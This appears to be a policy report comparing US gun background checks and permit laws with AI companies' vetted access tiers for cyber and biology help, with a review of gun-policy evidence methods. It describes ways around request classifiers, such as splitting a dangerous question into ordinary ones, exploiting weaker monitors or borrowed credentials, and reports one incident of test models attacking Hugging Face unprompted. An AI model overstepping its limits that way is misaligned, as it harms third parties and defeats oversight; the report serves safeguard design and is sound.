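# What firearm access controls suggest about identity-based access to dangerous AI capabilities

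## How gun buyers and AI customers are checked

Identity-based access control means checking who a person is, and something about their past or work, before giving them access to something dangerous. In the United States, the Gun Control Act of 1968 sets out who may not have a gun, and since 1994 the Brady Act has required background checks on people who buy from licensed dealers. AI companies have recently started doing something similar, limiting certain kinds of help with hacking or laboratory biology to customers they have checked. These arrangements are new, and there is little evidence yet on whether they prevent harm. This report compares them with gun laws because gun laws are old enough for researchers to have measured what happened after states adopted them.

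### Buying a gun from a dealer

Anyone who regularly sells guns as a business in the US needs a federal licence, and a licensed dealer must check the buyer. There were 128,690 active federal firearms licences in fiscal year 2024, according to *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes*, by the research organisation RAND. Dealers and pawnbrokers held about 42% of them, and collectors and manufacturers held most of the rest. RAND cites an estimate that 15.4 million guns were sold that year.

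A 30-year-old goes to a gun shop to buy a pistol in a state where dealers send background-check queries directly to the FBI. (Dealers did this in 31 states in 2021. In the others, a state agency does some or all of the querying.) The dealer and the buyer together fill in a federal form, Form 4473. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses dealers, describes the steps in *Revising Firearms Transaction Record, "Form 4473"* (2026), a set of proposed changes to the form. The dealer first writes down the details that identify the gun. The buyer then enters a name, address and date of birth, and answers yes-or-no questions about whether the law bars them from having the gun.

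Those questions follow the Gun Control Act's list of prohibited persons. The list includes people convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. It also includes people in the country illegally, people dishonourably discharged from the military, and people with a domestic violence conviction or certain restraining orders. A buyer must be 21 for a handgun and 18 for a rifle or shotgun. Another question is whether the person at the counter is the actual buyer. It is meant to catch straw purchases, in which someone who can pass the check buys for someone else. The buyer signs a statement on ATF's form acknowledging that a false answer is a felony.

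If the buyer gives a disqualifying answer, the sale ends there. Otherwise the dealer looks at the buyer's government-issued photo ID, completes another part of the form and contacts the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs. *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025) describes what the search covers. One database holds criminal histories tied to fingerprints (about 83 million records at the end of 2021). Another holds records such as active warrants and protection orders (7 million), and a third holds records of people barred from having guns, most of which are not in the other two (25 million). For non-citizens, the search can also include immigration databases.

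The dealer then gets one of three answers:

- **Proceed.** The dealer may hand over the gun. The check covers a single transaction and goes stale after 30 days. ATF has proposed stretching this to two months.
- **Denied.** The search turned up a disqualifying record, and the dealer may not complete the sale. The buyer can appeal.
- **Delayed.** The search turned up something unclear, such as an arrest with no recorded outcome, and FBI staff need time to look into it.

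According to ATF, 91% of transactions between 2022 and 2024 got an instant response. If a response is delayed and the FBI has not decided after three business days, federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun unless state law forbids it. For buyers under 21, the wait can be up to ten days. If the buyer already has the gun when the FBI finds that they were a prohibited person, the FBI refers the case to ATF.

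Denials are rare. Davis and colleagues count about 22.4 million applications for gun transfers and permits in 2021, of which the checking agencies denied 371,000, or 1.7%. (The FBI's own tally of checks, 25.05 million in 2025 according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026), is not directly comparable, since one application can generate more than one query.)

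### Buying a gun from a private seller

Now suppose the same person skips the shop and answers an online advert for an old pistol, placed by a private seller in the same state. They meet in a car park, and the buyer pays cash for the gun. Federal law requires no form or NICS query for this sale, so in a state with no extra rules, they don't have to do anything else.

The list of prohibited persons also applies to private sales, such as one in a car park. A prohibited person commits a crime by taking the gun, and the seller commits one by knowingly handing it over. The Congressional Research Service report *Gun Control* notes that gun-rights supporters often make this point when they oppose wider checks. But the seller commits a crime only if he knows the buyer is prohibited, and a seller who asks no questions usually doesn't know. A private seller who does want a check has to ask a licensed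 dealer to run it.

The common name for this exemption, the "gun-show loophole", is misleading. The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, points out that licensed dealers have to run checks at gun shows just as they do in their shops. The exemption depends on the seller, regardless of venue. Some observers also object to "loophole" because Congress left private sales out on purpose.

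The line between a private seller and a dealer is in dispute. According to ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, the statute defines a dealer as someone who intends to buy and sell guns repeatedly, mainly for profit. A 2024 regulation, ATF's *Definition of 'Engaged in the Business' as a Dealer in Firearms*, aimed to bring more sellers under the licence requirement without requiring every private sale to go through a dealer. A federal court struck the regulation down in June 2026, according to the gun-rights outlet News2A. ATF had proposed repealing the regulation a month earlier, but it has appealed the ruling, according to Knighton (2026) in *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision*.

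Nobody has a reliable count of how many guns change hands outside the dealer system. Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026), in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*, cite survey estimates that people get 28–43% of guns from sources other than licensed dealers. This is an upper bound on the share transferred without a background check, since some states require checks on those transfers too.

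### What some states add

States have two main ways of tightening the federal system, and the difference between them runs through most of the research.

A comprehensive, or universal, background check law extends the point-of-sale check to private sales. The two people from the car park would typically have to meet at a licensed dealer's shop, where the dealer would run the same query as for an ordinary customer.

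A permit-to-purchase law moves the background check earlier and puts a government agency in charge of it. The buyer applies to a state or local agency, usually the police, which runs the check and issues a permit or licence that the buyer must show to the seller. Davis and colleagues counted twelve states, plus the District of Columbia, with such systems in 2021. Unless an exemption applies, a buyer in Maryland first needs a Handgun Qualification License and then files a separate application for the particular gun. The Maryland State Police require that application whether the gun comes from a dealer, a private seller or a relative's will.

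Many states have neither kind of law. *Background Checks on All Gun Sales*, by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, counts 22 states that require a background check, a permit or both for handgun sales.

Denial rates are a poor guide to how well permit laws and instant checks screen people, partly because they depend on who applies. In 2021, state agencies denied 4.4% of applications for purchase permits, compared with 1.7% for instant checks. But Illinois alone produced about three-quarters of those permit denials, and without it the permit rate drops to 1.7%, the same as for instant checks. Local agencies, which issue the permits in some other states, denied 5.0%.

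### Why an AI company would answer some customers and refuse others

With AI, a defender and an attacker can make the same request. Suppose a customer gives a model the code of a program that hospitals use to store X-rays, and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider in and write a short program proving that the flaw is real. A hospital's security team would want this so that they could fix the flaw and run the short program again to confirm that the fix worked, but a criminal gang could use the same answer against every hospital that has not yet installed the fix. Knowledge or technology that can be used both to protect and to harm is called dual-use.

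Biology has the same problem. A customer might say that a virus won't grow in cell culture and ask what is going wrong. Vaccine makers grow viruses, as do gene therapy labs, which use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. Their experiments often fail for mundane reasons, and much of their work is finding out why. Someone growing a virus to hurt people would run into the same failures. They may well have no experienced colleague to ask, and a model that troubleshoots well could give them that help.

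A company could have its model refuse all such requests, but that would mainly burden people who follow the rules. The flaw in the hospital software exists whether or not a model finds it, so refusing to help the security team leaves it there for someone else to find. Meanwhile, an attacker may be able to use another tool, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Refusing everyone makes more sense where the possible harm is enormous and attackers' alternatives are poor, which is one reason the right policy could differ between biology and cyber.

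The model also can't verify customers' claims about themselves from the conversation alone. Anyone can type "I work in hospital security", whether or not it's true. To treat honest customers and liars differently, the company needs information from outside the conversation.

The most capable commercial models run on servers that the developer or its partners control, and each request arrives through a customer's account, so the company can apply different rules to different accounts. For an approved account, it might turn on reduced refusals, a setting in which the model answers sensitive requests that it would refuse from an ordinary user. It might also loosen the filters that screen requests and answers, or offer a separate model. Each level of access, with its own entry requirements and permitted requests, is called an access tier.

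An AI company can watch how a customer uses its model and cut off access, because the company keeps the model and supplies only the answers. A gun dealer loses control once the customer leaves with the gun, and an AI company does too if it releases the model's parameters for download.

### Knowing who someone is and knowing whether to trust them

Identity verification means confirming that customers are who they say they are. An AI company can use a passport scan to confirm that a customer is Jane Smith, but the scan doesn't show what she wants to do with a working attack on hospital software. Vetting means judging whether to trust an identified customer with a particular capability.

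A gun purchase includes both identity verification and vetting. The dealer verifies identity by checking photo identification. A passport alone is not enough at present, because it shows no home address. The vetting is a search for disqualifying records. It is minimal, since the buyer does not have to give a reason for wanting the gun and nobody calls an employer or a reference. The dealer also certifies having no reason to believe that the buyer plans to use the gun in a felony or pass it to a prohibited person, but ATF has proposed removing that line from the form as redundant. In effect, the system approves anyone for whom it finds no disqualifying record, including someone planning a first crime.

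Identity verification fails when someone uses a stolen account or a forged document. Even when the identity is correct, vetting misses customers who have a clean history but intend harm. Neither does much to prevent diversion, where an approved customer passes a gun or a login to someone who was never approved.

Identity verification is useful even without vetting. A customer banned for misuse cannot return with just a new email address, and investigators have a name to start from. ATF similarly uses gun purchase forms to trace guns that police recover.

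An AI company has less information for vetting customers than a gun dealer does. Congress defined who is prohibited from buying guns, and courts and police supply the records. Apart from sanctions lists, an AI company has no comparable database of people who should not get help with virology, so it has to set its own criteria. The natural approach is to ask for positive evidence, such as an employer or a research project that explains the request. That probably works better in biology than in cybersecurity, because most work on dangerous viruses happens inside institutions with safety committees, while many skilled cybersecurity defenders are freelancers or hobbyists with no institution to vouch for them.

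Background checks on gun buyers are better judged by whether shootings and deaths fell, because the number of refusals doesn't show whether the checks work. US checks have produced about 4.8 million denials since 1994, but a buyer refused by a dealer can try a private seller the next day, and many of those refused might never have hurt anyone. Judged by outcomes, two kinds of state law appear to differ. Charbonneau and colleagues found no detectable effect of comprehensive background check laws on gun robberies and assaults in five states, while RAND (2026), at the end of a decade of reviewing gun research, had grown more confident in the evidence for permit-to-purchase laws. If that difference is real, it matters a lot to an AI company deciding whether to check more customers or to check them more thoroughly.

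## How AI companies tier access to cyber and biological capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI check some customers much more thoroughly than others. A freelance bug hunter who applies for Anthropic's lowest cyber tier can expect a decision in about two days. A company that wants to rehearse attacks on a power grid faces a much longer review, and the US government takes part in it.

### Connecting a request to an approval

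Approving customers is only useful if software can tell, while a model is answering, whether a request is sensitive and whether the customer is allowed to have the answer. Wybitul (2025) proposed a design for this in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. In advance, and with help from experts in the field, the developer sorts sensitive material into categories by subject and risk and decides what a user must prove to access each category.

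Wybitul's example from pathogen biology has three levels of access. Basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, require an ID check. Information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification, such as a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

Suppose a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, because a vaccine trains the immune system to recognise those features. Someone who wanted a virus to slip past the immune system would need to know it too. Under Wybitul's design, the request goes through these steps:

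1. The model starts to answer, and a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) puts the answer in the high-risk virology category.
2. The system looks up the user's account in the company's database to see whether it carries a biosafety certification.
3. If it does, the user gets the answer. If it doesn't, the system stops the model and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer.
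4. If the classifier isn't confident about the category, the system can let the model finish, keep a more detailed log, and add a safety review before the user sees anything.

A model will usually refuse to explain how to help a virus evade immunity, but an attacker can split that question into a series of more ordinary ones, each of which a student might ask, and combine the answers. To counter this, the system refuses borderline questions by default, so the attacker needs a credential for the ordinary questions as well.

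Honest users would need to be verified too. Verification would let them get answers the model used to refuse, but it would be a new chore for questions the model used to answer. To set an upper limit on how often this would happen, Wybitul estimated that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. An ID check would cost under $2 per user.

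The 0.85% is a share of everyone's queries, so it is a poor measure of the burden on a virologist, who might need verification for most of a day's work. The claim that companies can answer previously refused questions for verified users without hurting safety also assumes that the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. An attacker who can borrow or steal a credential can get answers that the company used to refuse. Gun laws offer some evidence on how often people get around a check like this.

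The classifier is the least certain part of the design. Wybitul considered three ways to build it, none of which anyone had tested for this purpose:

- The developer could train a separate model for each set of permissions. This would be hard to attack, because a model can't reveal what it never learned, but the developer might have to maintain dozens of models.
- It could train one model with a removable module for each sensitive subject. An attacker who kept the virology module switched off to avoid detection would lose the virology as well. This is still only a theory.
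- It could screen the model's answers with a separate classifier. Companies already know how to do this, but the classifier has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it watches, and attackers can exploit the difference.

Some dangerous projects may require only knowledge that honest researchers also need. Even with a better classifier, a company couldn't block such a project by withholding one rarely used piece of knowledge, so it would have to rely on its judgement of the customer.

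### What customers get without approval

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

An ordinary customer who sets off those safeguards often still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most applications, flagged cyber requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. This adds a weaker answer to Wybitul's basic options of answering, logging and refusing. It makes a false alarm less disruptive for an honest customer, but the access tier then restricts only what the stronger model can do beyond the weaker one, which has its own safeguards.

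A single job can include both ordinary and sensitive work. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1, the previous version, could look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Fable could have searched for a flaw in the hospital security team's X-ray software. But the team's request for a short program to prove that the flaw was real would have gone to an Opus model unless the team had approval.

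### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic offered approved security workers one level of access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three levels, each covering recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

Including the cheaper models in access controls makes sense because they are nearly as capable as the best one. Anthropic reports that on CVE Rediscovery, a test of finding known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. A company that controlled access only to its best model would leave most of that capability without access controls.

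**Defense Access** is for protective work, such as responding to a break-in, taking malware apart, or working out which reported vulnerabilities are real. Organisations can apply, and so can individuals, including independent researchers, open-source maintainers, and bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws. Individuals have to show a government photo ID. Approved organisations have no default limit on how many staff can use the tier.

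**Red Team Access** is for attacking systems with the owner's permission. A red team tests an organisation's defences by behaving like an intruder. At this level the model will help with penetration testing, attack tools and exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must provide evidence of their competence as well as their identity.

**Specialized Access** covers authorised attacks on systems that many people depend on, such as flight operating systems, power grids and transfers between banks. It also covers research into the most severe techniques. Each organisation can have up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government, and applicants must explain what they need to do that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators towards Defense Access because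 most want to protect their systems and don't need to rehearse attacks on them.

The boundary between the lower two tiers can be blurry, as the hospital's security team illustrates. Defense Access includes confirming that a vulnerability is real, and Red Team Access includes developing exploits, so a short program that proves a flaw exists arguably falls under both. Defense Access would probably be enough if the team only wanted to confirm the flaw and test the fix, but a request to make the program work reliably on other hospitals' systems would look like Red Team work.

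Some activities stay banned at every level: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), damage in the physical world, extortion, and election interference. The ban also covers any request with stated malicious intent, but an approved customer who hides such intent can ask for the same exploit as an honest one. The text of the request may not show whether the target's owner has agreed to the test. For in-house red teams, Anthropic asks the customer to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and relies on the customer to answer truthfully.

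Anthropic also relies on the customer to choose the right people. It verifies the organisation and the person who applies, but on business accounts that allow it, an administrator then decides which employees get access. Anthropic recommends giving the higher tiers only to the teams that need them. On the smaller Team plan, Defense Access switches on for every user in the organisation.

For Anthropic's top two access tiers, the customer organisation must attest that it runs background checks, among other security measures. Much of the vetting therefore happens in the customer's own hiring process, where Anthropic can't see it. A gun dealer, by contrast, checks the person who will leave the shop with the gun.

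### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began in early 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI was adding tiers. The highest tier included access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

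Anthropic was much more restrictive at the time. It had given its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing, which it later extended to roughly 150 more. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

By September OpenAI was itself choosing a few organisations to get access first. In July, models it was testing had planned and carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that only a small group of partners, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, would at first get the full cyber abilities of OpenAI's next model, Astra. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could, under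 the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. OpenAI planned to widen access later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

Daybreak now has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI has given a few individuals access to Red as an exception.

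What a customer gets also depends on which model they use:

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
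| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-6 Cyber is in effect a third tier. An organisation with Red can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but OpenAI has to approve it separately for the newer model and verify its security setup. (An older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, remains available only to customers who already had it.)

Anthropic offers the same models in each tier and varies what customers may do with them. OpenAI varies both the permitted activities and the models, keeping Blue customers one step behind. For example, an independent researcher with Blue gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but ordinary refusals on GPT-6.2 Sol. The promised wider access to GPT-6 Astra is only partly in place, since Blue users get reduced refusals on it only inside an organisation that has Red.

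Giving the newest models only to the most heavily vetted defenders at first allows them some time to find and fix flaws before a larger group can look for them. It probably also limits the damage from a bad approval. But the benefit shrinks if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Independent defenders also have to wait longer for the best tools.

After approval, the organisation still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, Codex, the user then has to turn on reduced refusals, which are off by default. This does little to stop a determined insider, but it keeps reduced refusals out of work that doesn't need them.

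OpenAI doesn't only search for disqualifying records when it decides on an application. It considers the applicant's identity, risk and intended use, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Someone buying a gun from a shop doesn't have to offer any such wider benefit. This benefit is reasonable to consider when access is scarce, but doing so favours large companies and well-known researchers over competent people who are little known.

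### Biology programmes

OpenAI has two main access routes for biologists. One is for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life sciences research, and the other is for OpenAI's general-purpose models.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind for business customers in the US in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Customers must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users.

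OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and only it includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access needs another review to get Research access.

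OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, even though Research customers have the more powerful model. Research customers have also been through a further review, so OpenAI seems to be watching customers more closely where it knows less about them. A gun dealer can't make up for a lighter review of a buyer by monitoring them more closely.

Organisations apply for GPT-Rosalind under a business agreement with OpenAI. The head of a lab at a US university can instead apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan. Approval covers only that lab, not everyone with an email address from the university. University labs outside the US can't use the academic plan, so they would need access through an institutional agreement.

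The second route, set out in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use general-purpose models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a hospital could plausibly justify work on diagnostics. Permitted uses include developing vaccines and treatments, public health, genomics and supervised teaching. The organisation must name someone to oversee access, and it must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

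OpenAI also gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services through a special access programme. It weighs their biosafety and security controls before granting access, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Approved customers get Mythos with safeguards adjusted for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stay in place. When Anthropic announced the programme alongside Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled only a first group of participants, and the model was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, with Mythos 5.2, it was inviting life sciences researchers to apply. The announcement describes a single level of access, compared with three tiers for cyber.

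Anthropic and OpenAI would now handle the question about viral surface proteins much as in Wybitul's design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* lists virology among the subjects that Fable 5 passes to Opus 5, a weaker model, so a vaccine researcher without approval who asked Fable 5 about antibodies would probably get an answer from Opus 5. A colleague at an organisation in the Life Sciences Verification Program could ask Mythos. The colleague could also use one of OpenAI's general-purpose models if the organisation's approved application covered vaccine development.

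Wybitul wanted a credential showing that the user can handle dangerous material responsibly. The biggest change in OpenAI's biology programmes is that they approve an institution for a purpose, and the institution decides who can make requests. This is easier to run and doesn't rely on certificates that some countries don't issue. But a careful institution can employ a careless or malicious person, and the check made when that person sends a request won't reveal it.

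Approval to use cyber capabilities doesn't extend to biology. A company with Specialized Access can test attacks on a power grid, but its staff are still subject to Anthropic's biology safeguards.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Main programmes | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program; OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program; OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Trusted Access for Biology Research |
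| Can individuals apply? | Yes, for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue | Not at OpenAI; Anthropic invites life sciences researchers to apply |
| What applicants have to justify | Security work on systems that they own or have permission to test | Research with a legitimate purpose and institutional oversight |
| Where Fable 5.2 usually sends flagged requests | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| US government's part | Helps review applications for Specialized Access | Helped develop Anthropic's programme |

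Offering cyber access to individuals but requiring an institution for biological access fits the fact that many cyber defenders work alone, while most work on dangerous viruses happens inside institutions. The requirement still excludes some honest biologists, such as scientists between jobs.

### Who decides on the tiers

Unlike gun dealers, AI companies largely write their own access rules, and they sell to the customers who meet them. According to Forlini, OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to approve people. It also has reason to be careful, because an attack by an approved customer would badly damage the programme. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

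The US government already has some influence over these decisions. It has a part in Specialized Access and the Life Sciences Verification Program, and it has also controlled access to a whole model, Mythos 5. Export controls applied to the model, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, go much further by proposing that public bodies run the tiers. Earlier proposals mostly concerned a developer's own choices. Toh and Jain cite Irene Solaiman, who described a range of ways to release a model, from fully closed to fully open. They also cite Toby Shevlane, who proposed "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface that the developer can monitor and shut off. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes are examples of structured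 access.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** would consist of deliberately limited systems that anyone could use anonymously or download.
- **AI for Exploration** would serve researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that tighten as the systems become more capable.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** would be open only to vetted organisations, with every use traceable to someone accountable.

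A system's tier would depend on its capability, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a developer couldn't get a powerful system into the bottom tier by calling it educational. An independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, would certify the tier.

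The most attractive part of the proposal is that it takes the decision away from the seller, as a permit-to-purchase law does. Its weakness is that Toh and Jain assign a tier to a whole system. Their scale for independence puts systems that can create their own subagents at the top, which pushes those systems towards the frontier tier. Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, and Anthropic sells it to the general public. Under these rules, someone who uses it to build spreadsheets might need to belong to a vetted organisation.

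Wybitul's design and the current programmes avoid that by restricting particular requests, so most customers never need approval. A public body could in principle do the same, deciding who qualifies for help with exploits or virology while the companies run the classifiers, much as the FBI runs the background check and the dealer hands over the gun. It might also give rejected applicants someone other than the company to appeal to. A gun buyer can appeal an FBI denial, whereas a security team that Anthropic turns down can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

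## How strong the evidence on gun laws is

Gun laws can help an AI company design access tiers only if researchers can tell what effects those laws had. This is hard because legislatures choose gun laws, sometimes in response to violence, so the laws aren't randomly assigned to states. Connecticut, for example, responded to a mass shooting at its state lottery's headquarters by passing a law that lets police seize guns from dangerous people. States with strict laws also differ from other states in wealth, policing and gun ownership.

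Much of the research has compared states with different laws in a single year. *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting Materials* (Hoch, Nabel and colleagues, 2026) calls studies that follow states over time more powerful. A state's geography and hunting traditions are much the same before and after a new law, so they can't explain a sudden change in its death rate.

### Comparing changes between states

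Suppose that an invented state, Alder, starts requiring permits to buy guns, while its neighbour Birch changes nothing. These are their yearly gun homicides per 100,000 people, averaged over the five years before and after Alder's law:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (new permit law) | 6.0 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| Birch (no new law) | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |

Gun homicides rose in both states, but much faster in Birch. If Alder's rate had risen by 1.0, as Birch's did, it would have reached 7.0. It reached only 6.3, so the estimated effect of the law is 0.7 fewer gun homicides per 100,000 people, a 10% reduction. This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one state's change from the other's. Simpler comparisons would not show the reduction, because Alder's rate rose after the law and was then higher than Birch's.

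The estimate depends on the assumption that Alder would have followed Birch's trend without the law. Researchers can check whether the two states' trends matched in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened in Alder without the law. If Alder also hired thousands of police officers that year, the estimate would include their effect as well as the law's.

The estimate also depends on whether the comparison uses absolute or percentage changes. Birch's rate rose by 1.0, or 20%. If Alder's rate had also risen by 20%, it would have reached 7.2, and the law's estimated effect would be 0.9, or 12.5%. Both methods are defensible, and real studies involve many more such choices because they use dozens of states and adjust for things like poverty.

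### Building a comparison state

Birch may just be a poor match for Alder. The synthetic control method replaces Birch with a weighted mix of states that resembled Alder before the law.

Say a third state, Cedar, had a gun homicide rate of 7.5 in both periods. A mix of 60% Birch and 40% Cedar had a rate of 6.0 before the law, the same as Alder's. After the law, the mix's rate was 6.6 and Alder's was 6.3, so the estimated effect is now a reduction of 0.3, less than half of the first estimate.

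In a real study, an algorithm picks the weights so that the mix tracks the state year by year over a long period and usually also resembles it in things like income and population density. Researchers leave out states that passed similar laws. To see whether the gap could be chance, they run a placebo test, pretending that each of the other states in turn passed the law and repeating the calculation. If 8 out of 30 states with no new law show a gap as big as Alder's, Alder's gap could easily be chance.

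*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviews 17 studies that used this method. Nine also used another method, and the results broadly agreed. But several studies never found a good match, mainly because the outcome was rare or varied widely from year to year. The method also works properly only if the state passes no other gun laws during the study period.

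### Checking deaths that don't involve guns

Neither method can rule out that something else changed in Alder at the same time, so researchers also look at outcomes the law shouldn't affect. A permit law that works by making guns harder to get shouldn't reduce burglaries. If burglaries fell as much as gun homicides did, better policing or a stronger economy would be a more likely explanation than the law.

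Checking outcomes that a gun law shouldn't affect has strengthened some findings and weakened others. According to Degli Esposti and colleagues, a study of Australia's 1996 gun buyback found a fall in homicides but no effect on road deaths, which makes the homicide result more believable. Another study linked Missouri's decision to let 19-year-olds carry concealed guns to a 32% rise in gun suicides among young people. But suicides by other means rose by a similar amount in the same group, so the new law may not have been the cause.

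The check against non-gun deaths can be harder to interpret for suicides and homicides, because some people who can't get a gun will use another method. This substitution would raise non-gun deaths, while a general improvement in a state would lower them. Hadah looked for substitution in a difference-in-differences study of waiting periods and gun suicide, and found no evidence of it.

### RAND's ratings

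In January 2026, RAND published the fifth and final scheduled edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, its review of studies like these. It draws on 207 studies of 18 types of policy, up from 67 studies in the first edition.

For each combination of a policy and an outcome, RAND gives a rating. The definitions date from the first edition of RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* in 2018:

- **Inconclusive** means that studies of similar quality disagree, or that the only study found an uncertain effect.
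- **Limited** means that at least one study without serious flaws found a statistically significant effect (one that would be unlikely to appear by chance if the law did nothing), even if other studies found nothing clear.
- **Moderate** means that two or more studies found significant effects in the same direction, and no study with equally strong methods contradicted them.
- **Supportive** means that at least three studies, using at least two independent sets of data, found effects in the same direction. These effects can be significant or merely "suggestive", which is a weaker standard. One rigorous experiment would also be enough.

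RAND still used the three-study rule for its top rating in the third edition, according to The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence.

The table shows RAND's ratings of the evidence that laws controlling who can get or keep a gun reduce harm. The 2026 ratings are as reported in Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026). The rating for surrender rules comes from RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), which announced the third edition.

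| Policy | Rating |
|---|---|
| Storage laws, which penalise leaving guns where children can get them | Supportive for gun suicides, unintentional shootings and gun homicides among children and teenagers |
| Minimum ages above the federal ones | Supportive for gun suicides among young people; limited for all suicides among young adults |
| Waiting periods between buying a gun and receiving it | Moderate for gun suicides and all homicides; limited for all suicides and gun homicides |
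| Dealer checks | Moderate for gun homicides |
| Private-sale checks | Moderate for all homicides |
| Gun bans for people under domestic violence restraining orders | Moderate for killings of intimate partners, both with guns and overall |
| Permit-to-purchase laws | Limited for gun homicides, all homicides and mass shootings |
| Extreme-risk orders, which remove guns from someone a court considers dangerous | Limited for gun suicides and all suicides |
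| Surrender rules, which make prohibited people hand over their guns | Limited in 2023 |

Several of these ratings used to be lower. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence for raising the minimum age to 21 as limited, and the evidence on surrender rules and extreme-risk orders as inconclusive. According to The Trace (2024), the evidence on extreme-risk orders and suicide had risen to limited by the fourth edition, but the orders' effect on homicide was still unresolved.

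### What a "limited" rating means

In the table, "limited" describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of a law's effect. The table therefore doesn't show that extending checks to private sales works better than requiring permits, or that an AI company should check more customers rather than check them more thoroughly.

In the studies that Degli Esposti and colleagues reviewed, gun homicides fell by an estimated 28–40% after Connecticut introduced permits, and the reviewers called the evidence for permit laws compelling. These are very large effects, but the studies covered only two states, Connecticut and Missouri. For private-sale checks, the same review found no effect on gun deaths in any of the states studied. RAND's higher rating for those checks is based on other studies. Its review covers research only through the end of 2024, so it doesn't include Charbonneau and colleagues'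 later finding of no detectable effect in five states.

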